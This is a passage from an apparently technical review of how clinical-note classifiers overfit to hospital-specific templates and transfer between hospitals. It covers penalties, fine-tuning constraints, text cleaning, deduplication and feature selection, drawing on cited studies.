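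A language model can help list the writing patterns a classifier may have come to depend on. *UNMASK* (2026) gives a model batches of training texts without their labels and asks for surface patterns that recur but shouldn't matter to the task. For each pattern, the model also writes a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text, so the developer can see exactly which texts contain the pattern and count them. A later step tests the suspected patterns by editing texts.

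A developer can test whether the classifier relies on a cue by editing notes. They could paste the hospital's self-harm template into notes about chest pain and see whether the predicted probability rises, or replace one ward's headings with another's. Replacing text is usually more informative than deleting it, because a note with a missing section may differ from the training notes in ways unrelated to the cue.

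Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, tested Llama 8B on 16 diseases in discharge summaries by changing one gender word in the prompt and leaving the note as it was. The model's answer changed for 9.7% of notes for gout and 53.5% for hypertension. A small model may change its answer after any rewording, so such a test is most convincing alongside a control edit that should make no difference.

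Another option is to remove templates from all the notes and retrain. Cahoon and colleagues built a tool that strips templated passages and repeated copies, which removed 47% of the text in 1,000 patients' records. F1 for predicting outcomes such as readmission changed by between −0.011 and +0.018. The models evidently didn't need the templates at their own hospitals, but these results don't show whether they had relied on them before or would now transfer better. A retrained classifier can also switch to another local cue. The tool ignores passages shorter than 50 characters, so a stock phrase of three or four words would stay in the notes.

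Editing notes can reveal that a classifier relies on a cue only if someone thought to edit that cue. Some templates also carry real information. For example, a nurse opens a self-harm risk form after deciding that the patient may have self-harmed. The form can be a good clue at another hospital only if that hospital uses one too.

### What a second hospital adds

Each of these checks uses variation that exists inside the development hospital or that the developer invents. Holding out a ward helps only if staff on different wards write differently, and a developer can swap a template only after suspecting that the classifier depends on it. Reading the weights may reveal a hospital-wide habit, like the pasted safety-plan line, but not how staff at other hospitals write. External validation tests the classifier's dependence on all these habits at once, including those that nobody listed.

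A shortcut learned at one hospital can also work at a second. *Clinical Machine Learning Can Perform Well by Learning the Dataset* describes a benchmark built on physiological recordings, in which patients counted as negative only if they had at least 2,192 days (six years) of follow-up, so negative recordings were older. Ranking patients by recording date alone gave a ROC AUC of 0.799 across hospitals and 0.751 on hidden validation data, almost the same as the best official entry's 0.752. Models that used the raw signal scored 0.683 to 0.701 across hospitals but only 0.501 to 0.556 on the hidden data.

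The selection rule applied at every hospital, so testing across hospitals did not expose it. For clinical notes, the receiving hospital's sample should therefore come from the ordinary notes the classifier would read in use, not from cases chosen by the development hospital's rules.

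## Regularisation: penalties, dropout and early stopping

Unregularised logistic regression gives an infinite weight to a word that occurs only in positive notes, because each increase in the weight moves the predictions for those notes closer to 1. This happens whether the word is "overdose" or a misspelling of "yesterday". Regularisation penalises large weights, so a word gets one only if it improves the fit on many notes.

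### Ridge, lasso and elastic net

Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2010), in *Regularization Paths for Generalized Linear Models via Coordinate Descent*, describe the algorithm behind glmnet, a widely used program for penalised regression. For a label with two values it minimises

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[y_i\log p_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\right]+\lambda\left[\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\sum_j w_j^2+\alpha\sum_j|w_j|\right]$$

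In this formula, y is 1 for a positive note and 0 for a negative one, p is the predicted probability, and each w is the weight of one term. The part before λ measures how badly the predictions fit the labels. The part after it is the penalty, and λ sets its strength. The penalty uses the squared weights when α = 0 (ridge regression), their absolute values when α = 1 (the lasso), and a mix of both when α is in between (an elastic net). The penalty does not include the baseline b.

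Suppose a hospital has 200 labelled notes, 20 of them positive. "Overdose" occurs in 12 positive notes, a gout drug occurs by chance in three, and neither occurs in any negative note. Each word is modelled separately, coded 1 where it occurs, with a baseline log-odds of −2.2 (a risk of 10%). Ridge with λ = 0.01 gives "overdose" a weight of 2.5 and the gout drug 1.1. The predicted risk for a note that mentions only the gout drug is then 25%, which is too high but far better than the 100% predicted by the unpenalised model.

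The lasso can remove the gout drug. It gives a word a nonzero weight only if the word's value times the prediction error, averaged over all notes, exceeds λ. For "overdose" that average is 12 × 0.9 / 200 = 0.054, and for the gout drug it is 0.0135. With λ = 0.02, "overdose" gets a weight of 2.9 and the gout drug gets exactly 0.

A common setting weakens this protection by first rescaling every feature to the same spread, which magnifies rare words. After rescaling, the two averages are 0.23 and 0.11, so the average for "overdose" is about twice the other instead of four times.

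When words tend to occur together, ridge pulls their weights towards each other, while the lasso tends to pick one word and drop the rest. In a leukaemia dataset with 72 patients and 3,571 genes, Friedman and colleagues note that the lasso can use at most 72 genes, whereas ridge gives every gene some weight. An elastic net drops many features but tends to keep correlated ones as a group.

### Choosing the strength of the penalty

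Developers usually choose λ by cross-validation. The program finds the smallest λ at which every weight is zero, then tries progressively smaller values, typically 100 in all, down to a thousandth of the first. The developer takes the λ with the lowest average loss on the held-out folds and retrains on all the notes. Because those folds were used to choose λ, a fair estimate of the classifier's performance requires nested cross-validation.

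Cross-validation can also use a criterion other than the loss to choose λ. *Comparison of Natural Language Processing of Clinical Notes* used a lasso on word counts from admission notes to predict severe complications of childbirth, and chose the λ with the highest ROC AUC in ten-fold cross-validation. This criterion favours good ranking but not well-calibrated probabilities.

### What penalties do in small samples

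The strongest evidence on penalties comes from prediction models built on structured data, such as age and blood tests. Most of these models have a few predictors, so they are much simpler than a text classifier that uses thousands of words as predictors.

Van Calster, van Smeden and colleagues (2020), in *Regression shrinkage methods for clinical prediction models do not guarantee improved performance*, simulated 60 situations that differed in sample size, number and strength of predictors, correlation between predictors and frequency of the outcome. For each, they drew 1,000 development samples, fitted a logistic regression to every sample in eight ways and tested the models on a million simulated patients. They focused on the calibration slope, which is ideally 1.

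Penalties brought the slope closer to 1 on average, although ridge often went too far, with a median slope above 1 in small samples. But the slope also varied more from sample to sample under most penalties than without one. The table shows the typical error for five genuine, uncorrelated predictors and an outcome that half the patients have, measured as the root mean squared logarithm of the slope. An error of 0 is perfect, and 0.69 corresponds to a slope that is wrong by a factor of two.

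| Patients in development sample | No penalty | Ridge | Lasso | Bootstrap shrinkage | Firth's correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.25 | 2.23 | 4.05 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| 50 | 0.71 | 1.39 | 2.91 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| 200 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 500 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Bootstrap shrinkage multiplies all the weights by one factor estimated from resampled data. Firth's correction removes a known bias in logistic regression and has no penalty strength to tune. Both beat the unpenalised model at every sample size, though Firth's correction shrinks the weights only a little. Ridge and the lasso did worse than the unpenalised model with 30 or 50 patients and slightly better with 100 or more.

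This is one of the less favourable situations for ridge, which did better when predictors were correlated, as words in notes usually are. The lasso figures for the smallest samples also partly reflect Van Calster and colleagues' choice to assign a slope of 10 whenever the lasso dropped every predictor.

Their most worrying result is that the amount of shrinkage a method applied was usually negatively correlated with the amount the sample needed, except with Firth's correction. A likely reason is that when predictors look strong in a sample by chance, the model overfits, but they also look strong in cross-validation on that sample, which therefore selects a weak penalty.

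In *Penalization and shrinkage methods produced unreliable clinical prediction models*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2021) simulated 500 datasets at each of ten sizes, from 100 to 1,000 patients, with five real predictors and 15 noise predictors. In smaller samples, the chosen penalty strength, λ, varied more, and the calibration slope varied more with it. At the smallest sizes, slopes for some methods ranged from about 0 to 5. With large samples they lay roughly between 0.8 and 1.2, and the choice of method hardly mattered. Taking the median λ over 200 bootstrap samples made ridge more stable, while switching from five to ten cross-validation folds made almost no difference.

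Riley and colleagues also show how uncertainty in the shrinkage factor affects predictions for individual patients. They predicted blood pressure a year ahead from seven measurements, using 262 patients with hypertension. The bootstrap gave a shrinkage factor of 0.94, with a 95% interval from 0.77 to 1.18, so it was unclear whether the weights should shrink or grow. Using one end of the interval instead of the other changed the prediction by more than 10 mmHg for seven patients. With a random subset of 50 patients, the factor was 0.78, the interval ran from 0.43 to 1.21, and ten patients' predictions changed by more than 10 mmHg.

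### What remains at the recommended sample size

Both groups conclude that a penalty is no substitute for data. Riley and colleagues recommend collecting enough patients that the weights need to shrink by no more than 10%. For P candidate predictors, the main formula is

$$N=\frac{P}{(S-1)\,\ln\!\left(1-R^2/S\right)}$$

where S is the target shrinkage factor, usually 0.9, and R² is the share of variation the model should explain, on a scale whose maximum for a yes-or-no outcome is below 1. Without better information, a cautious choice is 15% of that maximum. Ten predictors of an outcome that half the patients have then require 749 patients.

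Martin, Riley and colleagues (2021), in *Developing clinical prediction models when adhering to minimum sample size recommendations*, tested models at these sizes. With 749 patients, five real predictors and five noise predictors, the median calibration slope over 500 simulated datasets was 0.90 without a penalty, 1.03 with ridge and 1.09 with the lasso. The middle 95% of slopes ranged from 0.75 to 1.12 without a penalty, 0.84 to 1.36 with ridge and 0.83 to 1.45 with the lasso. The penalties therefore reduced overfitting but made overly cautious predictions (slopes above 1) more likely. The median ROC AUC was almost identical for all methods.

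Martin and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data from MIMIC-III. A model predicting death in hospital with 23 parameters needed 2,590 patients. On a random subset of that size, the corrected slope was 0.90 without a penalty, 0.98 with the lasso and 1.06 with ridge, and ROC AUC was 0.74 in all three cases. On all 28,859 patients, the slope was already 0.99 without a penalty. They also tried a popular rule that takes the strongest penalty whose cross-validated loss is within one standard error of the best. On the subset, this rule gave ridge a slope of 1.83, which means its predictions were badly underfitted.

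Text classifiers are far outside the range of these studies. If 1.5% of notes are positive, the same formula gives a minimum of about 411,000 notes for 1,000 candidate words. The Melbourne self-harm classifier had fewer notes than that and almost twice as many features. The figure is not a real requirement, because the formula is for unpenalised models and a word like "overdose" explains more than the formula's cautious default value. But it does mean nearly every text classifier depends heavily on its penalty.

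All three simulation studies tested models on new patients from the same population as the development sample. Martin and colleagues call their test set "external data", but its patients come from the same simulated population. The results therefore concern small-sample overfitting and do not measure performance at a second hospital.

### Penalised models outside the development data

Fridgeirsson, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing penalization methods for linear models on large observational health data*, tested penalties externally. They used five large American databases of insurance claims and health records to predict 21 outcomes, such as stroke and insomnia, in patients starting treatment for depression. They compared seven kinds of penalty, one of them tuned in two ways, which gave 840 models. They then tested each model unchanged on the four other databases, for a total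 of 3,360 external validations.

The lasso and elastic net had the best ROC AUC in the development database and in the other four. The best and worst methods differed by an average of 2.8 percentage points both internally and externally. A penalty that was particularly good at removing cues that hold in only one database should have ranked higher in the external tests, but the order of the methods did not change. Calibration was less consistent, as two methods that keep very few features were the best calibrated internally but had no clear lead elsewhere.

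There are two reasons for caution in applying this to notes. The study had no unpenalised model for comparison, so it ranks the penalties without showing how much any of them helped. The five databases also shared one coding vocabulary, so a code for diabetes means roughly the same thing in all of them, whereas notes from different hospitals have no such shared vocabulary.

*Validation of Prediction Models for Critical Care Outcomes Using Natural Language Processing* (Marafino, Park and colleagues, 2018) is an older study but more relevant to clinical notes. Its ridge-penalised model predicted death in hospital from vital signs, laboratory results and the TF-IDF values of 1,000 frequent terms. Marafino and colleagues trained the model at one of three hospitals, two academic centres and a community hospital, and tested it at each of the others. ROC AUC ranged from 0.854 to 0.923, and adding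 the terms raised it by between 0.02 and 0.08 for every pair of hospitals.

A penalised model can learn information from notes that is useful at another hospital. Marafino and colleagues didn't vary the penalty, so how much it contributed is unknown. Their ridge penalty did not remove "OHNS", an abbreviation for head and neck surgery that many hospitals write as "ENT", from the terms that the model associated with survival.

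### When a template and a true sign always occur together

A small example shows why a penalty can't be expected to remove such cues. Suppose every self-harm note at the development hospital contains both the word "lacerations" and a pasted line about a safety plan, and no other note contains either. The data then determine only the sum of the weights for the word and the line. If that sum is 4 and the baseline is −3, a self-harm note gets z = 1 and a probability of 0.73.

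The ridge penalty is smallest when identical features share the weight equally. Putting all the weight on one feature gives a penalty of 4² = 16, while two weights of 2 give 2² + 2² = 8. Friedman and colleagues give the general rule that each of k identical features gets 1/k of the weight. At a receiving hospital without the template, a self-harm note therefore loses half of this weight, so z = −3 + 2 = −1 and the probability is 0.27, below the Melbourne threshold of 0.32.

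The lasso penalty is 4 for any split of 4 into two positive weights. In practice the algorithm picks one feature, and the choice can depend on something as arbitrary as column order. If it picks "lacerations", the classifier transfers perfectly, but if it picks the template, the classifier gives every self-harm note at the new hospital a probability of 0.05.

Real notes are less favourable because a template always has the same wording, while descriptions of an injury vary. Suppose nurses describe the injury in five ways ("lacerations", "lacs", "cuts" and so on), each in a fifth of the self-harm notes. The template's weight T helps in all of these notes, but each injury word's weight v helps in only a fifth. Ridge minimises T² + 5v² with T + v fixed at 4, which gives T = 3.33 and v = 0.67. The template therefore has five sixths of the combined weight, and the model gives a self-harm note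 without it a probability of only 0.09. The lasso puts all the weight on the template. TF-IDF partly offsets this because it gives rarer words larger values.

Strengthening the ridge penalty shrinks both weights but leaves their five-to-one ratio unchanged. Cross-validation can't identify a better split of the weight, because every split produces the same predictions, and therefore the same score, at the development hospital. In glmnet a developer can set a separate penalty for each feature. If the template and "lacerations" always occur together, a penalty nine times as strong on the template leaves it with a tenth of their combined weight. But the developer has to know which phrase to penalise, and could then just delete it. Penalising differences in the model's behaviour across authors requires less knowledge of the phrases, but the developer has to know who wrote each note.

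### Constraining a fine-tuned language model

Fine-tuned language models have so many adjustable numbers that developers constrain the training process in several ways, often at once.

Dropout sets a randomly chosen share of the network's internal values, often 10%, to zero at each training step and scales up the rest to compensate. The network then can't depend on any single value. It is switched off when the classifier is in use.

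Weight decay is the counterpart of ridge. Each training step shrinks every weight slightly before adjusting it to the notes:

$$w\leftarrow(1-\eta\lambda)\,w-\eta g$$

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the step size, and g is the direction of adjustment computed from the notes. At common settings, weight decay has a tiny effect. With a learning rate of 0.00002, a decay of 0.01 and 22,000 steps, a weight that gets no adjustment from the notes shrinks by 0.4% in total. A developer who reports weight decay of 0.01 as a safeguard against overfitting may therefore have hardly constrained the model.

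Early stopping limits the training time. After each epoch (one pass through all the training notes), or more often, the developer measures the loss on validation notes kept out of training. The training loss usually keeps falling, while the validation loss falls and then rises as the model starts to memorise the training notes. Training ends when the validation loss has failed to improve for a set number of checks, and the developer keeps the version with the lowest validation loss. *When PCOS Meets Eating Disorders* (2026), which fine-tuned a language model on online posts about health, allowed five checks without improvement and also used a low learning rate of 0.000005. As with the choice of λ, the final score has to come from notes used for neither training nor validation.

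Early stopping does not remove the template problem. The template in the last example occurs in five times as many notes as each injury word, so its weight grows five times as fast in a linear model that starts with zero weights and learns by plain gradient descent. Whenever training stops, the weights have the same five-to-one ratio as under ridge.

Freezing keeps most of the pretrained network fixed and trains only the last layers. The idea is that the early layers hold general knowledge of language, which training on a few hundred notes could only damage.

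Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the whole pretrained network and adds a small trainable correction to many of its layers. *Structured Semantics from Unstructured Notes* (2025) gives the calculation for one layer with input x and output h:

$$h=W_0x+BAx$$

W₀ is the frozen weight matrix, and A and B are narrow matrices that training adjusts. If W₀ is 768 × 768, it contains 589,824 numbers, while A and B with a rank of 16 together contain 24,576, about 4% as many. Weight decay on A and B pulls the model back towards its pretrained state, which makes more sense than pulling all its weights towards zero.

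In a very large model, LoRA can still train many weights, even though they are a small share of the total. *Towards Multidisciplinary Summarization of Hospital Stays* (2026) used LoRA at rank 16 on all the main layers of Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion weights. Based on the model's dimensions, this gives about 200 million trainable weights, roughly twice as many as in an entire BERT-type model.

### Tests on clinical notes

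Irany and Akwafuo (2026), in *Selective Fine-Tuning of GPT Architectures for Parameter-Efficient Clinical Text Classification*, directly compared different degrees of freezing. They trained GPT-2, a small and now very old language model, on radiology reports from Boston to recognise whether a report mentions any definite or possible disease. They used 70% of the 50,000 reports for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing.

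| What training adjusted | Trainable numbers | Minutes per epoch | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the final classification layer | 1,500 | 13 | 67.5% |
| The last of 12 blocks and the final layers | 7.1 million | 15 | 91.0% |
| Everything | 124 million | 35 | 96.2% |

Irany and Akwafuo emphasise that training 6% of the model achieved most of the accuracy, but the unfrozen model made fewer than half as many errors. Its accuracy was as good on the test reports as on the validation reports, so with 35,000 training reports there was evidently little overfitting for freezing to prevent. Training only the final layer did no better than always answering "no disease", which would have been correct for the 67% of reports that were negative. The paper also lists an F1 of 0.99 and a ROC AUC of 0.94 for the unfrozen model. These two figures are probably swapped, since an F1 that high for the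 positive reports isn't possible at 96.2% accuracy.

The labels came from a program that applies rules to the report's text, so the models were learning to imitate those rules, which is much easier than judging whether a triage note describes self-harm. A hospital with 300 hand-labelled notes might see the opposite ranking.

*From Generative Modeling to Clinical Classification* (2026) argues that LoRA may overfit more than training the top layers alone, because it changes the model at every depth even though classification needs changes only in the top layers. This hypothesis is reasonable, but the paper does not directly compare the two methods. In Irany and Akwafuo's experiment, changing the model at every depth worked best.

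The usual advice to stop training after about three epochs has some support from Cho, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-guided Clinical Text Augmentation via Query-Based Model Collaboration*. They fine-tuned a Qwen-3 model with LoRA to predict 30-day readmission from MIMIC-III notes, and varied one setting at a time.

| Setting | Values tried | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Epochs | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0.599, 0.564, 0.615, 0.593, 0.567 |
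| LoRA rank | 4, 8, 16, 32 | 0.545, 0.582, 0.599, 0.593 |
| Learning rate (millionths) | 1, 10, 20, 40, 100 | 0.510, 0.555, 0.595, 0.599, 0.582 |

Cho and colleagues' results are too noisy to support their conclusion that training past three epochs hurt generalisation. Accuracy fell from the first epoch to the second, rose at the third and fell again. In their main results, the same kind of model had a standard error of 0.03 over five runs, which implies that single runs typically differ from their average by about 0.07. The drop from 0.615 to 0.567 is smaller than that, and it would be unremarkable even if each figure in the table were an average of five runs.

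F1 rose from 0.37 at rank 4, the tightest constraint, to 0.54 at rank 16, and stayed there at rank 32. The choice of model mattered more than any of these settings. Without added training data, a fully fine-tuned BERT-type model reached 0.721 on the same task, compared with 0.526 for the Qwen-3 model.

Other recent studies report their settings without testing alternatives. *Towards Multidisciplinary Summarization of Hospital Stays*, whose models sort sentences from clinical notes into categories, reports a gap of less than 0.08 between training and validation loss and cites this as a sign that the models had not overfitted. The small gap is fair evidence that the models did not learn chance patterns in the training data, but it does not show whether they relied on templates.

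*Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding* (2025) trained models to assign codes to German tumour diagnoses using the wording of official classifications, then tested them on diagnoses as they appear in practice. It used dropout of 0.1 and weight decay of 0.01 to keep the models from fitting the official wording too closely. It tried only one value of each, so the results can't show whether either setting helped.

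No published study seems to have varied dropout, weight decay, early stopping, freezing or LoRA rank in a classifier of clinical notes and then tested each version on notes from a second hospital. A group that already has labelled notes from two hospitals would need few extra resources to do this. It could train each version on the first hospital's notes with several random seeds and test every run at both hospitals. A setting that only reduces small-sample overfitting should raise both scores by about the same amount, while one that reduces reliance on hospital-specific cues should raise the second hospital's score by more.

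## Simplification: cleaner text, fewer features and smaller models

Besides penalizing weights, a developer can simplify the problem by cleaning the text, keeping fewer terms or choosing a smaller model. Each of these gives the classifier fewer chance patterns to fit, so each should narrow the gap between the training score and the internal test score. Few researchers have tested whether they also narrow the transfer gap.

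### Cleaning the triage notes

The Melbourne self-harm classifier reads notes only after a program has cleaned them in five steps. This is what the steps do to the sample note about the diazepam overdose:

| Step | Original | Cleaned |
|---|---|---|
| Expand shorthand | L) arm | left arm |
| Split joined tokens | 20x5mg | 20 x 5 mg |
| Correct spelling | tearfull | tearful |
| Replace slang names of drugs | diaz | diazepam |
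| Drop tokens without letters | 20, 5, 15, 2/7 | (removed) |

To correct spelling, Rozova and colleagues compiled a vocabulary of 20,115 words and abbreviations that occur in the training notes. They looked for the correct spelling of every other word in those notes, which produced a dictionary of 43,909 misspellings and their corrections. Someone has to review the corrections but doesn't have to label any notes. Searching for corrections takes a lot of compute, so for new notes the program only looks words up in the finished dictionary.

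Cleaning should reduce small-sample overfitting, because three spellings of "agitated" that each occur in two notes become one word that occurs in six. It also lets the classifier use misspelled words in new notes. When the team repeated the whole development process on raw notes, the cross-validated PR AUC was 0.81, compared with 0.85 on cleaned notes.

Both scores come from the Royal Melbourne. Rozova and colleagues give no Latrobe score for the raw-text classifier, so the effect of cleaning on the transfer gap is unknown. Cleaning probably narrowed the gap, since it brought the Latrobe notes much closer to the Melbourne vocabulary, but the classifier still lost accuracy at Latrobe with cleaned text.

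The dictionary covers only misspellings that Melbourne nurses made between 2012 and 2017. It corrects "aggitated", for example, but not "agtiated". One self-harm note contained both "agtiated" and "polupharmacy" (polypharmacy, here meaning taking several drugs), and the classifier gave it a probability of 0.0012. Cleaning tools can therefore be as specific to one setting as classifiers. The abbreviation detector in *Deciphering Abbreviations in Malaysian Clinical Notes Using Machine Learning* lost accuracy when it was moved from cardiology to general medicine.

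Dropping numbers also loses information. The sample note now begins "taken x mg diazepam", which would read the same for two tablets as for twenty. The cuts are now "from ago" instead of from two days ago, and their timing matters because the annotators counted only current episodes. Word-based models make poor use of numbers, since each dose becomes a separate rare term. But at Latrobe, where "taken" and "mg" are common in ordinary complaints, the dose might have helped to distinguish an overdose from routine medication.

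Spelling correction seems to matter less in longer texts. Sarwar, Jimeno Yepes and Cavedon (2025), in *Assessing the Impact of the Quality of Textual Data on Feature Representation*, added misspellings and missing spaces to the MIMIC-III notes of 35,774 patients and predicted which patients would die. ROC AUC fell noticeably only when at least 10% of the words contained errors. They also studied progress notes from Australian aged care homes, where 7.5% of words had errors. Correcting about half of these errors with a language model changed ROC AUC for predicting falls and depression by only 0.002 to 0.004.

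The aged care study joined all of a person's selected notes into one text, so a misspelled word probably also appeared there with the correct spelling. A Melbourne triage note is so short that one misspelling can remove the only evidence. The studies also used different measures, and the Melbourne gain measures the combined effect of all five cleaning steps, not just spelling correction.

### Mapping words to medical concepts

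Spelling correction does not merge synonyms. Latrobe's nurses write "panadol" where Melbourne's more often write "paracetamol". Concept mapping replaces such terms with codes from a standard medical vocabulary. The opioid misuse classifier that Afshar and colleagues moved from Loyola to Rush uses cTAKES, a program that looks up phrases in the Unified Medical Language System, which contains over two million concepts. "Heroin abuse" and eight synonyms share one code, while "history of heroin abuse" has another.

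In principle, mapping could reduce two causes of the transfer gap. It merges different words for the same thing, if the vocabulary gives them the same code. It also discards phrases with no medical content, such as the mental health nurse's "Thank you for involving us". A pasted line that mentions suicidal thoughts would remain, because it contains a medical concept.

The opioid classifier ranked patients well at Rush, with a PR AUC of 0.79. It had learned from 15,651 concepts, while the Rush notes, about 40 times as numerous, contained 67,969. So at least three quarters of the concepts at Rush were new to it. Afshar and colleagues did not test how well a word-based classifier transferred between the same hospitals, so it is unclear how much mapping text to concepts contributed.

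### Cutting out sections and copied text

A discharge summary may have thousands of words, only a few of them relevant to the label. *Determinants of Training Corpus Size for Clinical Text Classification* argues that isolating the relevant parts may be worth more than labelling extra notes, but its experiments did not test this. In an older study, *Characterizing the Value of Information in Medical Notes* (Hsu, Karnwal and colleagues, 2020), models trained on selected parts of MIMIC-III notes predicted readmission and death better than models trained on the full notes.

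Many BERT-type models read at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), so developers have to shorten long notes. Alleva, Landi and colleagues (2025), in *Keyword-optimized template insertion for clinical note classification via prompt-based learning*, compared two ways to do this on five tasks, including depression and smoking status. Keeping the text around the first sentence with a relevant keyword worked better than cutting off the end of the note. A physician wrote the keyword lists in under ten minutes, without looking at the data.

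Selecting text can also create a transfer gap, as it did for the Utah influenza rules in Pittsburgh, where the section headings were different. A keyword list carries the same risk if staff at the receiving hospital use different words.

Copied text is the most obvious thing to remove. Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia found in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (2022) that more than half of the text in over 100 million notes was duplicated. About half of the duplication came from note writers reusing their own text and half from reusing other people's.

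Removing duplicated text usually does little harm. Liu, Capurro and colleagues (2022), in *“Note Bloat” impacts deep learning-based NLP models for clinical prediction tasks*, tested two ways of removing duplicates on four prediction tasks from a public database. Performance seldom suffered and sometimes improved significantly. They also found that adding copies of text to a note could turn a correct prediction into a wrong one. If staff at one hospital paste more text than staff at another, that difference alone could cause errors when a classifier trained at one is used at the other.

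How much duplicate text to remove depends on the kind of duplicate. In *Clinical Text Deduplication Practices for Efficient Pretraining and Improved Clinical Tasks*, Landi, Alleva and colleagues (2023) trained two clinical language models to classify smoking status from 398 discharge summaries and tested them on 104 others.

| Text removed | F1, ClinicalBERT | F1, GatorTron |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.529 | 0.648 |
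| Sentences repeated within a note | 0.583 | 0.673 |
| The same, plus irrelevant sentences repeated between notes | 0.604 | 0.665 |
| All repeated sentences | 0.466 | 0.437 |

The gains in the middle rows are small for a test set of 104 notes, but the drop in the last row is clear. Removing every repeated sentence shortened these notes by 96% and probably removed most mentions of smoking. Staff copy a patient's history forward because it is still true, so repetition alone is weak evidence that a sentence is useless.

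The irrelevant sentences include "See flowsheet for further details" and advice to call a doctor if chest pain develops. Such advice can cause classification errors. In the Boston heart failure study, Sumsion and colleagues traced some false positives to standard instructions such as "tell your doctor if you have CHF" (congestive heart failure).

Landi and colleagues trained a model to recognise irrelevant sentences, using text from Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston and the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York. On 100 sentences from a third source, 98% of those it marked as irrelevant were irrelevant. A cleaning tool can therefore work on notes from elsewhere, at least when its training data come from more than one hospital system. But the smoking classifiers were trained and tested on notes from the same source, as were the models that Cahoon and colleagues trained after stripping templates.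 These studies show that a classifier can do without most boilerplate at its own hospital, but not whether removing it helps at another.

### Keeping fewer terms

The Melbourne classifier could choose from tens of thousands of words and phrases. Its developers ranked them with the chi-squared statistic, which measures how far a term's distribution between positive and negative notes departs from chance:

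$$\chi^2=\frac{N(ad-bc)^2}{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}$$

Here a and b are the numbers of positive and negative notes that contain the term, c and d are the numbers that don't, and N is the total. The Melbourne program uses TF-IDF values instead of counts, but the principle is the same. The lasso also selects terms, but does so while fitting the weights.

Chi-squared feature selection protects only weakly against overfitting when the sample is small. Suppose 20 of 200 notes are positive. "Overdose", which occurs in 12 positive notes and no negative ones, scores 115. "Tearful", which occurs in six positive and four negative notes, scores 29. A gout drug that by chance occurs in three positive notes and no negative ones scores 27, so a cut-off that keeps "tearful" will probably keep the gout drug too.

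A larger sample solves that problem but not the problem of local cues. In the example with 10,000 triage notes, the mental health nurse's opening phrase occurred in 120 of the 150 self-harm notes and 480 others, so it scores about 1,480. If "lacerations" occurs in 60 self-harm notes and 200 others, it scores only about 840. A developer who keeps the highest-scoring terms will pick the phrase before "lacerations".

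When the Melbourne developers allowed the classifier to keep at most 3% of terms, keeping the top 2% worked best. The final classifier combines three models, each with its own selection of terms, for a total of 1,931 different terms. When they raised the limit to 15%, the best setting was 11%, or 10,706 terms, and the cross-validated PR AUC rose from 0.85 to 0.86. The standard deviation across folds was 0.01, so that gain is barely distinguishable from noise.

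The extra 8,775 terms therefore made almost no difference to performance at the development hospital. The model had more than 300,000 training notes, so there was little small-sample overfitting for a shorter list to prevent. Rozova and colleagues did not report the larger model's score at Latrobe. It might have done worse there because it contained more local phrases, or better because it contained more ways of describing an injury.

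The type of term a classifier uses may matter more than the number of terms. Melbourne's predictive single words carried over to Latrobe much more often than its three-word phrases, so a classifier built only on single words might transfer better, though it would lose phrases such as "no new lacerations". In the comparison of penalties across five American databases, the methods that kept the fewest features did not have the best ROC AUC outside the development database, which suggests that shorter lists have no general advantage.

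### Smaller models at the development hospital

On small clinical datasets, simple models often match or beat complex ones. Sumsion and colleagues compared three models on 2,800 notes from two Boston hospitals, together with diagnosis codes and medication lists. Logistic regression had a ROC AUC of 0.968 and a PR AUC of 0.921, and a random forest had 0.962 and 0.894. Logistic regression on the output of RoBERTa, a BERT-type model, had 0.866 and 0.766.

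The comparison gave the simple models an advantage. RoBERTa was frozen, not fine-tuned on the notes. The simple models counted keywords that had been highlighted for the annotators while they labelled the notes, and the task consisted almost entirely of telling whether a note affirmed a diagnosis it named.

Frozen embeddings, the lists of numbers that a pretrained model produces for a text, can still be a good choice. In the King's College London experiments on MIMIC-III, a random forest on frozen BERT embeddings beat a BERT model in which only the final layer was trained. The second model is a weak baseline, however, since training only the final layer also failed in Irany and Akwafuo's experiment with GPT-2.

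Sarwar and colleagues also found that TF-IDF features beat embeddings from clinical BERT models, both for deaths in intensive care and for falls and depression in aged care. In *Is a 9B Decision Foundation Model Needed for Symptom-to-Disease Classification?* (2026), logistic regression on TF-IDF features labelled 237 of 240 short symptom descriptions correctly, more than a fine-tuned model with nine billion weights did. These descriptions are much tidier than hospital notes.

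Complex models can perform slightly better where the label depends on judgement. *Using artificial intelligence to develop a measure of orthopaedic treatment success* (2025) classified notes by whether treatment had succeeded. The doctors who labelled the notes agreed only moderately. Bio-ClinicalBERT, which is pretrained on medical text, had a ROC AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.84 for the best model based on word counts. The difference is smaller than the variation between runs, so it is weak evidence of an advantage.

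### Simple and complex models at a second hospital

A simple model will not necessarily transfer better to other hospitals, even though it has less capacity to memorise its training notes. Limiting capacity mainly helps against chance patterns, and a model needs very little capacity to rely on a local cue. For example, a rule that flags every note opening with the mental health nurse's phrase has no parameters to tune, yet it finds 80% of self-harm notes at that nurse's hospital and none where nobody uses the phrase.

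Yuan, Yoon and colleagues (2025) report the best direct test in *Transformers and large language models are efficient feature extractors*. Doctors in Oxfordshire type a short reason for each antibiotic prescription, such as "UTI" or "sepsis?source". The researchers trained classifiers to sort these reasons into 11 categories, using the 4,000 most common entries from three Oxford hospitals, then tested the classifiers on 2,000 other prescriptions from Oxford and 2,000 from a hospital in Banbury, about 30 miles away.

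| Classifier | F1, Oxford | F1, Banbury | All labels correct, Oxford | All labels correct, Banbury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | 0.71 | 0.74 | 14% | 24% |
| Boosted trees on fragments of words | 0.86 | 0.84 | 72% | 68% |
| Fine-tuned BERT, general text | 0.93 | 0.97 | 88% | 95% |
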